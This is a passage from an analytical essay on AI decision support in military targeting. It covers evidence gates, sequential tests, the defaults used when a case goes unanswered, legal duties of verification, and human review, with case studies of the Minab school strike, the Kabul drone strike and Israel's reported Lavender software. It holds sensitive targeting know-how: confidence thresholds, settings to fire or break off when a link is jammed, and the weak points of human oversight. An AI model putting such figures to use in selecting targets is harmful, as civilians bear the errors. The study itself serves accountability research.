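*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes the second gate, which is for office software. It is a layer between AI agents and tools that might release software or send data outside the company. For each proposed action, the layer finds the rules that apply and the types of evidence they require, such as a change approval and a rollback plan. It then scores each submitted item on features that include its authority, its signature, how up to date it is and whether it contradicts other items. The layer accepts an item only if it is of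 a required type and its score reaches a threshold. Every required type needs at least one accepted item, so other documents, however many, cannot make up for a missing approval.

The layer returns "deny" if any rule forbids the action. It returns "review" if evidence is missing, if a rule requires a human decision, or if no rule covers the case. It returns "allow" only if none of these conditions applies. For the vehicle behind the farm, a typed requirement might be an image less than an hour old and a second observation from a different kind of sensor, neither of which a classifier score of 0.99 would satisfy.

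Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the design on 60,000 synthetic cases. It matched the prescribed answer in about 99% of them and never allowed an action that it should have stopped, but this mostly shows that the program follows its rules. The results were weaker on a separate set of 150 cases based on European and Austrian regulation, which two people labelled without seeing the software's answers. The rule-based systems were more cautious than the people, and a language model agreed with the people more often than those systems did. In a targeting cell, that caution would mean that more cases are held and more targets escape.

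The design also can't detect missing contrary evidence. Taking away a required item can never turn "review" into "allow", which removes one motive for hiding documents. But the contradiction check compares only the items it receives, so if a contrary item never reaches the gate, the remaining evidence looks consistent.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Pentagon has investigated but had published nothing by mid-October, when officials planned to withhold its report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what follows about the targeting therefore comes from press reports citing unnamed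 officials.

The facts about the site are firmer. The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* noted in March that archived pages from the school's website place the school beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images show the school building and the base inside one compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes pictures from 2018 that show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

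Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International put the total at 156, including 120 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives a total of more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to the same article, the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although a preliminary internal review found by early March that it was probably responsible. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

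The New York Times reported that Central Command officers made the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, much of the intelligence for the opening targets was more than ten years old, including the data on the IRGC site next to the school. The satellite pictures fit this, since a record made before the fence went up would show a single military compound.

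The reports describe more than one failed check. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News reports that staff looked at the building again in later years and that still nobody updated the database. In Drechsler and Plump's notation, the full evidence was "inconsistent", but the targeting record contained only the supporting evidence and so looked "confirmed".

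CNN's sources describe a failure much closer to the strike. The target-development platform displayed alerts that old records needed re-verification, but senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources blamed haste and said that this contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News. Central Command hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, which is sensible for any one record but lets the records of fixed sites go out of date together. If this account is right, the military had a working test for stale evidence and commanders overrode it. The Los Angeles Times reports that the civilian-protection staff, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, never reviewed the site.

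A check like ADMIT's T1 might well have admitted the school as a target, because the cited record existed in a trusted database. Requiring a recent image that an analyst had examined for signs of civilian use would have held the school back, provided that nobody could waive the requirement to save time.

The role of AI is unresolved. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and help prepare targets. Officials familiar with the inquiry told reporters that some personnel relied on it too heavily and expected it to catch old or conflicting intelligence. Zee News quoted Palantir's reply that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and found no evidence that the software malfunctioned. If both statements are accurate, users relied on the system for a check that Palantir did not consider part of its job. Palantir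 reportedly built tools afterwards for rechecking the underlying intelligence.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven proposed the site, but no public record confirms this. Either way, the known errors were in the evidence, and a better classifier working from the same database would have had the same outdated description of the site.

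### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber attacked Kabul airport, an American drone crew fired on a white Toyota Corolla in the city. They believed it carried explosives for a second attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the case and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes.

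People made this classification from video, but a gate on a score could easily repeat the mistake. Intelligence had warned of a white Corolla, and Said found that the force never tracked the car that the warning was about. White Corollas are common in Kabul. If one car in ten matched the description, a match could multiply the odds that a car was the right one by ten at most, which would still leave them low if they started at one in many thousands.

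The watchers then followed the car for about eight hours and collected more signs. One was a bag that changed hands and resembled the one used at the airport. Said confirmed that it was a computer bag. The same people interpreted every sign after they had begun to suspect the driver. They would probably have found an ordinary bag just as suspicious in an innocent man's hands, so the bag's likelihood ratio was close to 1. Ten such signs may add little evidence to the first suspicion, even if each seems to support it.

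The contrary evidence got less attention. A day of stops and errands also fitted an aid worker doing his job, but nobody seems to have given that explanation equal weight. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said stressed that the child was not obvious to a viewer who wasn't looking. A child nearby affects the expected civilian harm and makes a hidden bomb somewhat less likely, though it does not prove that a car is harmless.

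Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias in strike cells, such as assigning someone to challenge the prevailing view, and also recommended reviewing how crews check for civilians before a strike. A gate could support this by requiring an entry that gives the best innocent explanation, the signs that would distinguish it from the hostile one, and whether anyone had looked for those signs. An empty entry would count as missing evidence and hold the case. The crew in Kabul would have found this rule hard to follow, because they thought the car might be used to kill people at the airport within minutes.

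## What happens when the evidence falls short

A gate that holds a case only postpones the decision. The vehicle behind the farm is still there with its score of 0.8. The force can collect more data on the vehicle, pass the case to a person, let the case expire, or dismiss it.

More data helps when a sensor can supply the missing evidence. If fog hid a vehicle's roof, a radar pass or an hour's wait may show whether it has launch rails. A request for more data should name the sign that would settle the question, because a general order to keep watching tends to produce more of the evidence the force already has. The watchers in Kabul followed a car for about eight hours and grew more confident in their mistaken classification.

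Passing the case to a person makes more sense when the evidence conflicts. If one picture shows rails and another shows a bare roof, an analyst might notice that the pictures are of two different vehicles. But an analyst who gets only the blurred frame and the score has no more evidence than the software had.

A case expires when its evidence is too old to act on or the vehicle has gone, which leaves open what the vehicle was. A case is dismissed when the evidence settles that question, for example when a clear picture shows a serving hatch. The difference matters if the vehicle turns up again the next morning. The record of a dismissed van should still contain the clear picture, so that any new flag has to outweigh it. An expired case should reopen with all its old evidence, for and against, marked with its true age.

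### When nobody answers

A hold can't last forever, because drones run low on fuel and vehicles move. The software therefore needs a default outcome for when the time limit passes without a decision, and a bad default can make the rest of the gate useless.

The gate in the earlier cost table dismisses a case at 20% or below, admits it at 98.9% or above, and holds anything in between. If an unanswered hold becomes an admission, a vehicle with a 25% chance of being a launcher goes forward for a strike unless somebody objects in time. The admission threshold is then in effect 20% for every case that nobody reaches. If an unanswered hold expires instead, the threshold stays at 98.9%, but the force loses a target when a reviewer is too slow.

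A heavy workload also affects the two defaults differently. Suppose a team can review 60 held cases an hour, and half of held cases are harmless.

| Held cases per hour | Cases that time out | Harmless objects admitted unreviewed, if the default is to admit | Real targets let go, if the default is to expire |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 300 | 240 | 120 | 120 |

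A gate that admits on silence gives the least protection when the force is busiest.

Under the cost rule, the default for an unanswered case can reasonably depend on the evidence in hand, admitting at 97% but not at 80%. A vehicle at 97% is on hold only because another look is easy to get. Once another look is impossible, the original 95% threshold applies again and the rule favours admitting the vehicle. The default must still meet the legal minimum, including the presumption of civilian status, which has no exception for lack of time.

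An operator's silence can also mean that the radio link is broken. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Trumbull counts the ability to operate with degraded communications among the military advantages of autonomous weapons. If a weapon is set to attack when it loses contact, jamming removes the human check, but if it is set to break off, the enemy can protect a launcher with a jammer. Commanders therefore have a military reason to prefer the first setting, which is more dangerous for civilians.

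### Wald's rule for when to stop looking

A force that keeps collecting data needs to know when it has enough. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a rule for this in the United States during the Second World War, when inspectors of war supplies wanted to test as few items as possible. His sequential test tracks an evidence ratio, which is how much more likely the observations so far would be if the vehicle were a launcher than if it were not. The ratio starts at 1, and each look multiplies it by a new factor. The gate admits the case if the ratio rises to an upper limit and dismisses it if the ratio falls to a lower limit. Otherwise, the force looks again.

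The limits depend on two error rates that the force chooses in advance. If α is the chance of wrongly declaring a harmless vehicle a target and β is the chance of missing a launcher, the limits are approximately:

- admit at (1 − β)/α
- dismiss at β/(1 − α).

With α at 1% and β at 10%, the gate admits a target when the likelihood ratio reaches 0.90/0.01 = 90 and dismisses it when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. The upper limit works because any series of looks that ends in admission is at least 90 times as likely for a launcher as for a harmless vehicle. If the gate admits 90% of launchers, it can admit at most 1% of harmless vehicles.

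Suppose a camera reports "launcher" for 80% of launchers and 20% of other vehicles. A positive look then multiplies the ratio by 4, and a negative look divides it by 4. Three positive looks in a row give a ratio of 64, which is too low to admit, but four give 256, which is high enough. Two negative looks in a row give about 0.06, which is low enough to dismiss. The gate therefore admits once positive looks outnumber negative ones by four and dismisses once negative looks outnumber positive ones by two.

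On average, this takes about six looks for a launcher and just over three for anything else. A test with a fixed number of looks would need nine to stay within the same error limits. The actual error rates are about 0.4% and 6%, below the limits, because the ratio overshoots 90 and 0.1 instead of hitting them exactly.

The 1% is a false positive rate, so a ratio of 90 is not enough where launchers are rare. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, 95% certainty requires the ratio of 1,881 calculated earlier. With this camera, that means six more positive looks than negative ones.

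The ratio should also carry over from one sighting to the next. If the software resets it to 1 whenever the same van reappears, each appearance brings another 0.4% chance of a wrongful admission. Over 20 appearances with independent errors, the chance of at least one wrongful admission is about 7%.

### When looks repeat each other's mistakes

These figures hold only if errors in each look are independent, which is rarely true of successive video frames. At 30 frames a second, four positive frames take less than a seventh of a second, and a shadow that resembles a launch rail will probably appear in all of them. The software calculates 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, but the true ratio is still about 4. If every frame repeats the first, the gate admits 20% of harmless vehicles and dismisses 20% of launchers.

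Looks, like separate sources, usually share only some of their errors. Suppose the first positive look has a ratio of 4, but each later one has a ratio of only 1.5 given the looks before it. Four positive looks then give a combined ratio of 13.5 instead of 256, and it takes nine to pass the unchanged limit of 90.

A different angle or a different kind of sensor will usually help more than extra frames. If further looks barely change the ratio, the test could go on almost indefinitely, so a practical version needs a limit on the number of looks. If the test reaches that limit without a decision, the default applies.

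### Deferral in automated job interviews

In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) measured how often a gate defers and what deferring achieves. The experiment used automated job interviews, in which a language model reads a candidate's answer and recommends advancing the candidate, not advancing them, or deferring.

In the simplest version, the model scores each answer and defers if the average is neither high nor low. In the other versions, which are closer to the gates described earlier, the model classes the evidence on each of three criteria as positive, negative or insufficient. Positive evidence on all three advances the candidate, and clear evidence of poor practice on any one counts against the candidate. Most other combinations lead to deferral. One version also checks that the passages the model quotes appear in the answer. The strictest version adds a stability check on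 sets of three answers that say the same thing in different words, and defers all three unless they receive the same firm recommendation.

The table shows the results for 216 answers kept for the final test.

| Version | Deferred | Firm recommendations | Disagreed with the reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scores only | 62 | 154 | 3 (1.9%) |
| Evidence classes | 16 | 200 | 9 (4.5%) |
| With quotation check | 21 | 195 | 8 (4.1%) |
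| With quotation and stability checks | 32 | 184 | 7 (3.8%) |

A disagreement is not necessarily an error. The same family of models wrote the synthetic answers and most of the reference judgments, so the figures measure how consistently the system followed a procedure, not whether it picked good employees.

Scoring alone disagreed least with the reference but deferred almost twice as many answers as the strictest version. The stability check deferred 11 answers that had received firm recommendations, and 10 of those recommendations had agreed with the reference. All 10 came from sets in which two answers had received "advance" and the third "defer", so in each set one deferral cancelled two apparently sound recommendations. The check had worked better in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 recommendations it withheld had disagreed with the reference, compared with the three or four expected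 from withholding 26 at random.

In targeting, a check could be worth having even if most of its holds were unnecessary. With the earlier penalties of 19 for a wrongful strike and 0.2 for a hold, 11 holds total 2.2, far less than one wrongful strike. For an employer, the penalties are less unequal.

With evidence classes alone, the model wrongly advanced six candidates, judged against the reference. All six answers had been deliberately written to omit information needed for a judgment. This supports putting cases with missing evidence on hold even when the model assigns them a class.

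Alsayed warns that deferral alone is not effective human oversight. An organisation still needs a way to obtain more evidence, someone responsible for reassessing the case, and a way to challenge doubtful judgments. Otherwise, deferral may only move the uncertainty elsewhere. The experiment ended at deferral, so it did not test how well these measures would work. A person flagged as a target by software usually can't challenge the judgment, so the force would have to appoint someone to do it for them.

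### Weapons that classify after launch

A decision-support system can queue a held case, but a weapon in the air can only follow instructions that people gave it earlier or send it by radio. Sari uses the Harpy and the SPICE-250 to show ways to divide the work between people and weapons.

In standard use, the SPICE-250 is less autonomous than this comparison suggests, because the operator selects a target type and assigns a particular target to each weapon before release. Sari therefore also imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for several kinds of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery.

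| Task | Harpy | Search weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which class is lawful to attack | People | People |
| Set the profile and required confidence | People | People, using features the software has learned |
| Find a candidate | Weapon | Weapon |
| Match it to the profile | Weapon, by radar emission | Weapon, by appearance |
| Choose among several candidates | Not a separate task | Weapon, by priorities that people set |
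| Follow the target until the strike | Little needed, as it attacks on confirmation | Weapon |

Sari also sees a problem with weapons that learn. If a weapon adjusted its own target profile or confidence threshold, it would be hard to tell whether it was applying a legal decision that people had made or replacing it with a new one.

The two real weapons also handle failed identification differently. The Harpy aborts by default when the radar falls silent, which is a fairly small loss for its user because a silent radar can't track aircraft either. If the SPICE-250 can't find its assigned target, its manufacturer lets the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may strike another. The manufacturer has also mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. With that upgrade, a failed identification could lead to a different attack instead of a hold,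 so the second target would need at least as strict a check as the first.

### Whether a person can verify a target in advance

Lawyers disagree about when someone must assess the legality of these strikes. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) requires the assessment when the weapon is activated and treats each engagement as an attack that begins at that moment. The user must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes.

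The ICRC's main reason is that legal assessments require human judgment, and by definition nobody intervenes after activation. It also cites a landmine treaty under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays a mine. It acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins.

Nobody could make such an assessment for a weapon searching a city for a week, so the ICRC wants limits on area, duration and type of target. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning weapons of this kind that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, might be used by soldiers for a few hours and returned to civilian service before the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts of the text under discussion by states had included the military-by-nature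 restriction, but the July 2026 draft omitted it.

Sari replies that a person can't verify a specific target before anyone has found it. When activating the weapon, the user can decide that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but there is no particular vehicle to check yet. Part of the duty to verify therefore remains until the weapon has selected one. The same is true of the duty to assess proportionality, because the expected civilian harm depends on where the target turns out to be.

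In his shorter Lieber Institute article, Sari adds that the ICRC itself wants information checked up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it. If the attack starts at activation, a weapon that selects its own targets must do the later checking. He argues that a complete ban on delegating legal assessments would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

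Sari reads Article 57 as imposing a duty on people without requiring them to perform each step themselves. A weapon that withholds fire when its confidence is below a set threshold can apply the presumption of civilian status. But if a person could feasibly verify the target more reliably than the weapon, the duty requires that person to be involved, other things being equal.

The ICRC's working paper does not address Sari's argument, but its longer paper suggests a possible answer. It lets machines perform technical tasks but leaves people to judge whether those tasks are done well enough for the attack to be lawful. The user would then assess the whole arrangement in advance rather than the identity of each vehicle. If enemy tanks are the only objects in the area that could trigger the weapon, which tank it finds may not matter under the law of distinction.

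Trumbull took a related position in 2025, before Sari's article appeared. He holds that legal duties cannot be delegated to machines, but that an operator who limits when and where an attack can happen can still make a reasonable judgment beforehand. He points out that people who fire long-range conventional weapons also accept that circumstances may change before impact.

This answer works better in an empty desert than where military and civilian vehicles mix. According to the ICRC, activating an autonomous weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Trumbull's hypothetical weapon, which mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, would fail that test over a front line with ten buses. Sari's approach could permit a launch into a mixed area if the weapon's own checks were reliable enough, but the checks on Trumbull's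 weapon would be unlikely to meet that standard.

Sari's argument about timing is convincing, because nobody can confirm the identity of a vehicle that nobody has found. That doesn't make the weapon's check good enough to replace a person's. Turnbaugh's radar classifiers, for example, often failed to flag unfamiliar vehicles. Limits on time, place and target type reduce the opportunities for such mistakes, whichever view of the law is right.

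### Three ways to meet duties after launch

If some legal duties remain after launch, Sari sees three ways to meet them. A weapon that has found a launcher next to a house, for example, can return control to a person, make the assessment itself, or disengage.

| Response | Speed | Technical demand | Lost military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return control | Slowest | A working link that carries enough sensor data | Targets escape during the delay, and jamming can prevent an answer |
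| Delegate the assessment | Fast | Highest, because it includes proportionality | Least, if the assessment works |
| Disengage | Fast | Lowest, but the weapon must recognise civilians and civilian objects | Greatest where the two sides' targets and civilians are close together |

Sari calls returning control operationally self-defeating because it slows the attack. A guided bomb seconds from impact has no time for a delay, but the claim seems too strong for a weapon that can wait. According to one article he cites, the Harpy can search for two and a half hours, so a minute's delay might often do little harm.

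Letting the weapon make the assessment avoids the delay, but by wide agreement current systems can't do this. The weapon would have to weigh the expected harm to the house and the people in it against the military advantage of destroying the launcher. Even if it could count the people, it would still have to judge the advantage, which depends on the commander's plan and on what has happened since launch.

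Disengaging avoids this comparison, but the weapon has to detect the house before it can break off. If it fails to, the strike goes ahead. The weapon also has to break off when only civilian property is at risk, because harm to property requires a proportionality assessment too. In a town, this rule could prevent nearly every strike, and an enemy who knew it could park launchers beside houses.

A weapon could combine two of these responses by asking a person when there is time and disengaging if no answer arrives. This keeps the human check without treating a broken link as permission to attack. The weapon would still lose targets to jamming, and the person would need enough information and authority to refuse.

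### When holding fire costs lives

Disengaging is a much worse default for a ship under missile attack, because the missile keeps coming. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, can detect, evaluate, track and engage airborne threats without operator input during the engagement. The system can fire if its human supervisor does nothing, but the ICRC notes that the people supervising such close-in defences can cancel or suspend an attack.

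The duty to verify still applies, since the law's definition of "attack" includes violence used in defence. But the time available limits which checks are feasible. Suppose the crew has time for only five looks, and the sensor is as accurate as the camera in the sequential test. With the same limits of 90 and 0.1, the test will still be undecided for 54% of real missiles after the fifth look. The table shows how much the outcome then depends on the default.

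| Default after five looks | Missiles engaged | Harmless aircraft fired on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fire at everything still undecided | 95% | 15.5% |
| Fire if the evidence ratio is at least 4 | 92% | 5.3% |
| Fire if the evidence ratio is at least 64 | 74% | 0.7% |
| Hold fire | 41% | 0.2% |

Holding fire protects nearly all harmless aircraft but lets most missiles through. Compared with requiring a ratio of 4, firing at everything undecided engages only about 3 more of every 100 missiles but fires on about 10 more of every 100 harmless aircraft. The better choice between ratios of 4 and 64 depends partly on how many harmless aircraft are nearby and whether the ship has another defence. A commander who thinks only about the missile threat could easily choose a default that does unnecessary harm.

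Forces can make a default to fire less dangerous before an attack begins. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians or where they have taken measures to keep civilians out, and they typically aim the weapons at objects that are military by nature. The weapons therefore encounter fewer harmless objects. The Patriot crew in 2003 had less than a minute to decide, but friendly aircraft were returning to base through the same airspace.

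## Human review of machine classifications

A human reviewer confirms or rejects a decision-support system's proposals and is supposed to catch its mistakes. Wolf calls the share of false positives that the reviewer catches the "detection rate". The reviewer also rejects some correct classifications by mistake, and each of these errors loses a real target.

Suppose software classifies 1,000 vehicles as rocket launchers, and 100 of those classifications are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong classifications and 5% of the correct ones.

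| | Proposed | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Launchers | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Other vehicles | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 925 |

Of the 925 approved vehicles, 70 are not launchers. The reviewer has cut the share of mistakes from 10% to 7.6%, probably a smaller improvement than most people expect from human oversight. He would have to catch 55 of the 100 errors to bring it down to 5%, and about 91 to reach 1%, without rejecting any more launchers in either case.

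His approval is also weak evidence. He approves 95% of launchers and 70% of other vehicles, so an approval is only about 1.4 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle. For the infrared camera in the earlier example, the ratio was 20. A file marked "confirmed by an analyst" may therefore contain little more evidence for the classification than it did before the review.

Rejecting proposals lowers the share of errors only if the reviewer rejects wrong proposals at a higher rate than correct ones. If he rejected 75 at random, he would remove seven or eight errors, and the share of errors among the rest would stay at 10%.

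The benefit of review also depends on the software's accuracy. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, the same reviewer would catch 3 errors and reject about 50 correctly identified launchers. Even someone who thinks a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target would then find that review does about as much harm as good.

### Looking again and looking for something new

Wolf describes two ways a reviewer can find a mistake. One is to retrace the whole classification, which Wolf doubts anyone could do in the time a military operation allows. The other is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the data the software used, and judges whether the proposal looks right. Wolf expects the test's success to depend on the time available, the reviewer's training and working hours, and how understandable the software is.

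The other way is to check a feature that the software has not used. For the vehicle behind the farm, the reviewer might call a patrol that can see the vehicle's side.

A plausibility test can catch a misreading. If the software mistook a roof rack for launch rails, a person looking at the same picture might well see a roof rack. But if the picture is out of date or shows a plywood decoy, it will probably mislead the person too. Only the new feature can add independent evidence, and only if the same deception or fault would not affect it. This distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a reviewer who knows that an ice-cream van parks at that farm every Saturday also adds new evidence.

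Checking another feature takes time and causes some wrong rejections. A tired or inexperienced reviewer may also get the feature itself wrong.

Newer software could make both kinds of review harder. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers agents built on large language models that combine data from many sensors. Such an agent determines which sensor to use next and how to reconcile conflicting readings. In one example, radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 mph and a camera gives 38 mph, and the agent infers that both are measuring the same vehicle.

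If that inference were wrong, because a launcher was overtaking a van, the reviewer might see a single track and never learn of the discrepancy. Davidovic concludes that human judgment becomes ineffective in the parts of targeting where such agents work, though she says it is unclear how far forces have got with them. A reviewer with access to the raw readings could still find the mistake in a few cases, but armies want these agents because they have too much data for people to read.

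### The disputed account of Lavender

The best-known claims about human review in targeting concern Lavender, the Israeli software mentioned earlier. In April 2024, +972 and its sister publication Local Call published an account by the journalist Yuval Abraham that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials.

According to Wolf's summary of that account, the software rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone rated above a set threshold became a proposed target.

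According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male. Fortune (2024) contrasts this with earlier practice, in which Israel allowed an assassination only after a thorough assessment had found the target to be a senior Hamas operative.

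+972 also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) found even more troubling than the 20-second reviews. Those misidentified reportedly included people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

In Wolf's terms, the check for sex is a test of an added feature, since the reviewer looked for something he assumed the software could have got wrong. The check passes every wrongly marked man, so its value depends on how many of the wrongly marked people were women. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are civilians. If half of those 100 are women, a perfect check removes 50 and leaves 50 mistakes among 950 people, or 5.3%. But software trained on lists of men would probably give women low ratings already. If only 5 of the 100 are women, the check leaves 95 mistakes among 995 people, or 9.5%.

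The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to The Guardian, and The Washington Times (2024) reported the denial on 3 April. The two versions differ on nearly every point relevant to an admissibility gate.

| | +972's account | The IDF's statement |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates how likely each resident is to be a militant | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
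| What a listing means | Officers could adopt the list for strikes | It is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Human review | Often about 20 seconds, to check that the person was male | Analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions |
| Errors | About 10% of cases | No figure |

The IDF said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. That directly contradicts the reported rating. Its other answers conflict less with +972's reporting, and both versions could be partly true. A directive that requires independent examination is evidence of what analysts were supposed to do, while +972's sources described what they did. The IDF did not say in its statement how long a review took.

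Christopher Elliot's *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that using them risked violating the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets.

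Like Israel, the commentators Gal Dahan and Tal Mimran, whom Wolf cites, point to the other checks in the targeting process. This is a fair point if a later check also looks for misclassification. But an officer who estimates how many bystanders a bomb would kill is not checking whether the target is a militant.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also doubt part of +972's account. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the confidence threshold mattered more than the operator's review.

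The rating, the 10% and the 20 seconds remain unverified. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) makes the more general point that, without privileged access, it is hard to establish what part such software played in any particular use of force.

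### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong proposal, or to miss a problem because the software gave no alert. Some of the American personnel in the Minab case reportedly expected their software to catch old intelligence, an example of the second mistake. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it should be followed.

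Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a large early test of both with a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look and some features hidden.

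In most rounds, the participants then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI system, the estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

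But changing an answer is not always a mistake, because someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The curve is therefore better evidence of who listens to machines than of who trusts them too much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the comparison below, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI system's advice against a visual guide.

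| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a modelled share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They also paid more attention to the adviser's record, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made no significant difference.

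The last row of the table is doubtful evidence for Kahn and colleagues' claim that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and the analysis contains 516. A cadet who was already right and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice, so the 44% is probably a poor measure of distrust.

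The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, although its cause is unclear. The surveys were three years apart, the cadets volunteered for bonus points in a course, and they were much better at the task. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

The 92% figure can't be taken as the share of a targeting system's mistakes that trained reviewers catch, because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while a reviewer of proposed targets normally starts from the machine's label. Bad advice was also common in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct proposals in a row is probably less alert than a cadet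 who sees frequent mistakes.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting conditions. It used a detailed replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reported from the abstract that the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion instead of the automation bias many people fear. The aversion was greatest when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

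This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever software recommends. It does not refute +972's sources, because soldiers in an experiment are not working through a long list of names under orders to produce targets. Some of the reluctance may also have been unrelated to the software, since a strike that would kill many bystanders needs more justification however the target was found.

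Distrusting the machine doesn't make someone a good reviewer either. Suppose a distrustful reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the 1,000 proposals but also rejects 40% of the launchers. He approves 40 wrong proposals and 540 correct ones, so 6.9% of the approved cases are mistakes. That is only slightly better than the first reviewer's 7.6%, and he has wrongly rejected 360 launchers instead of 45.

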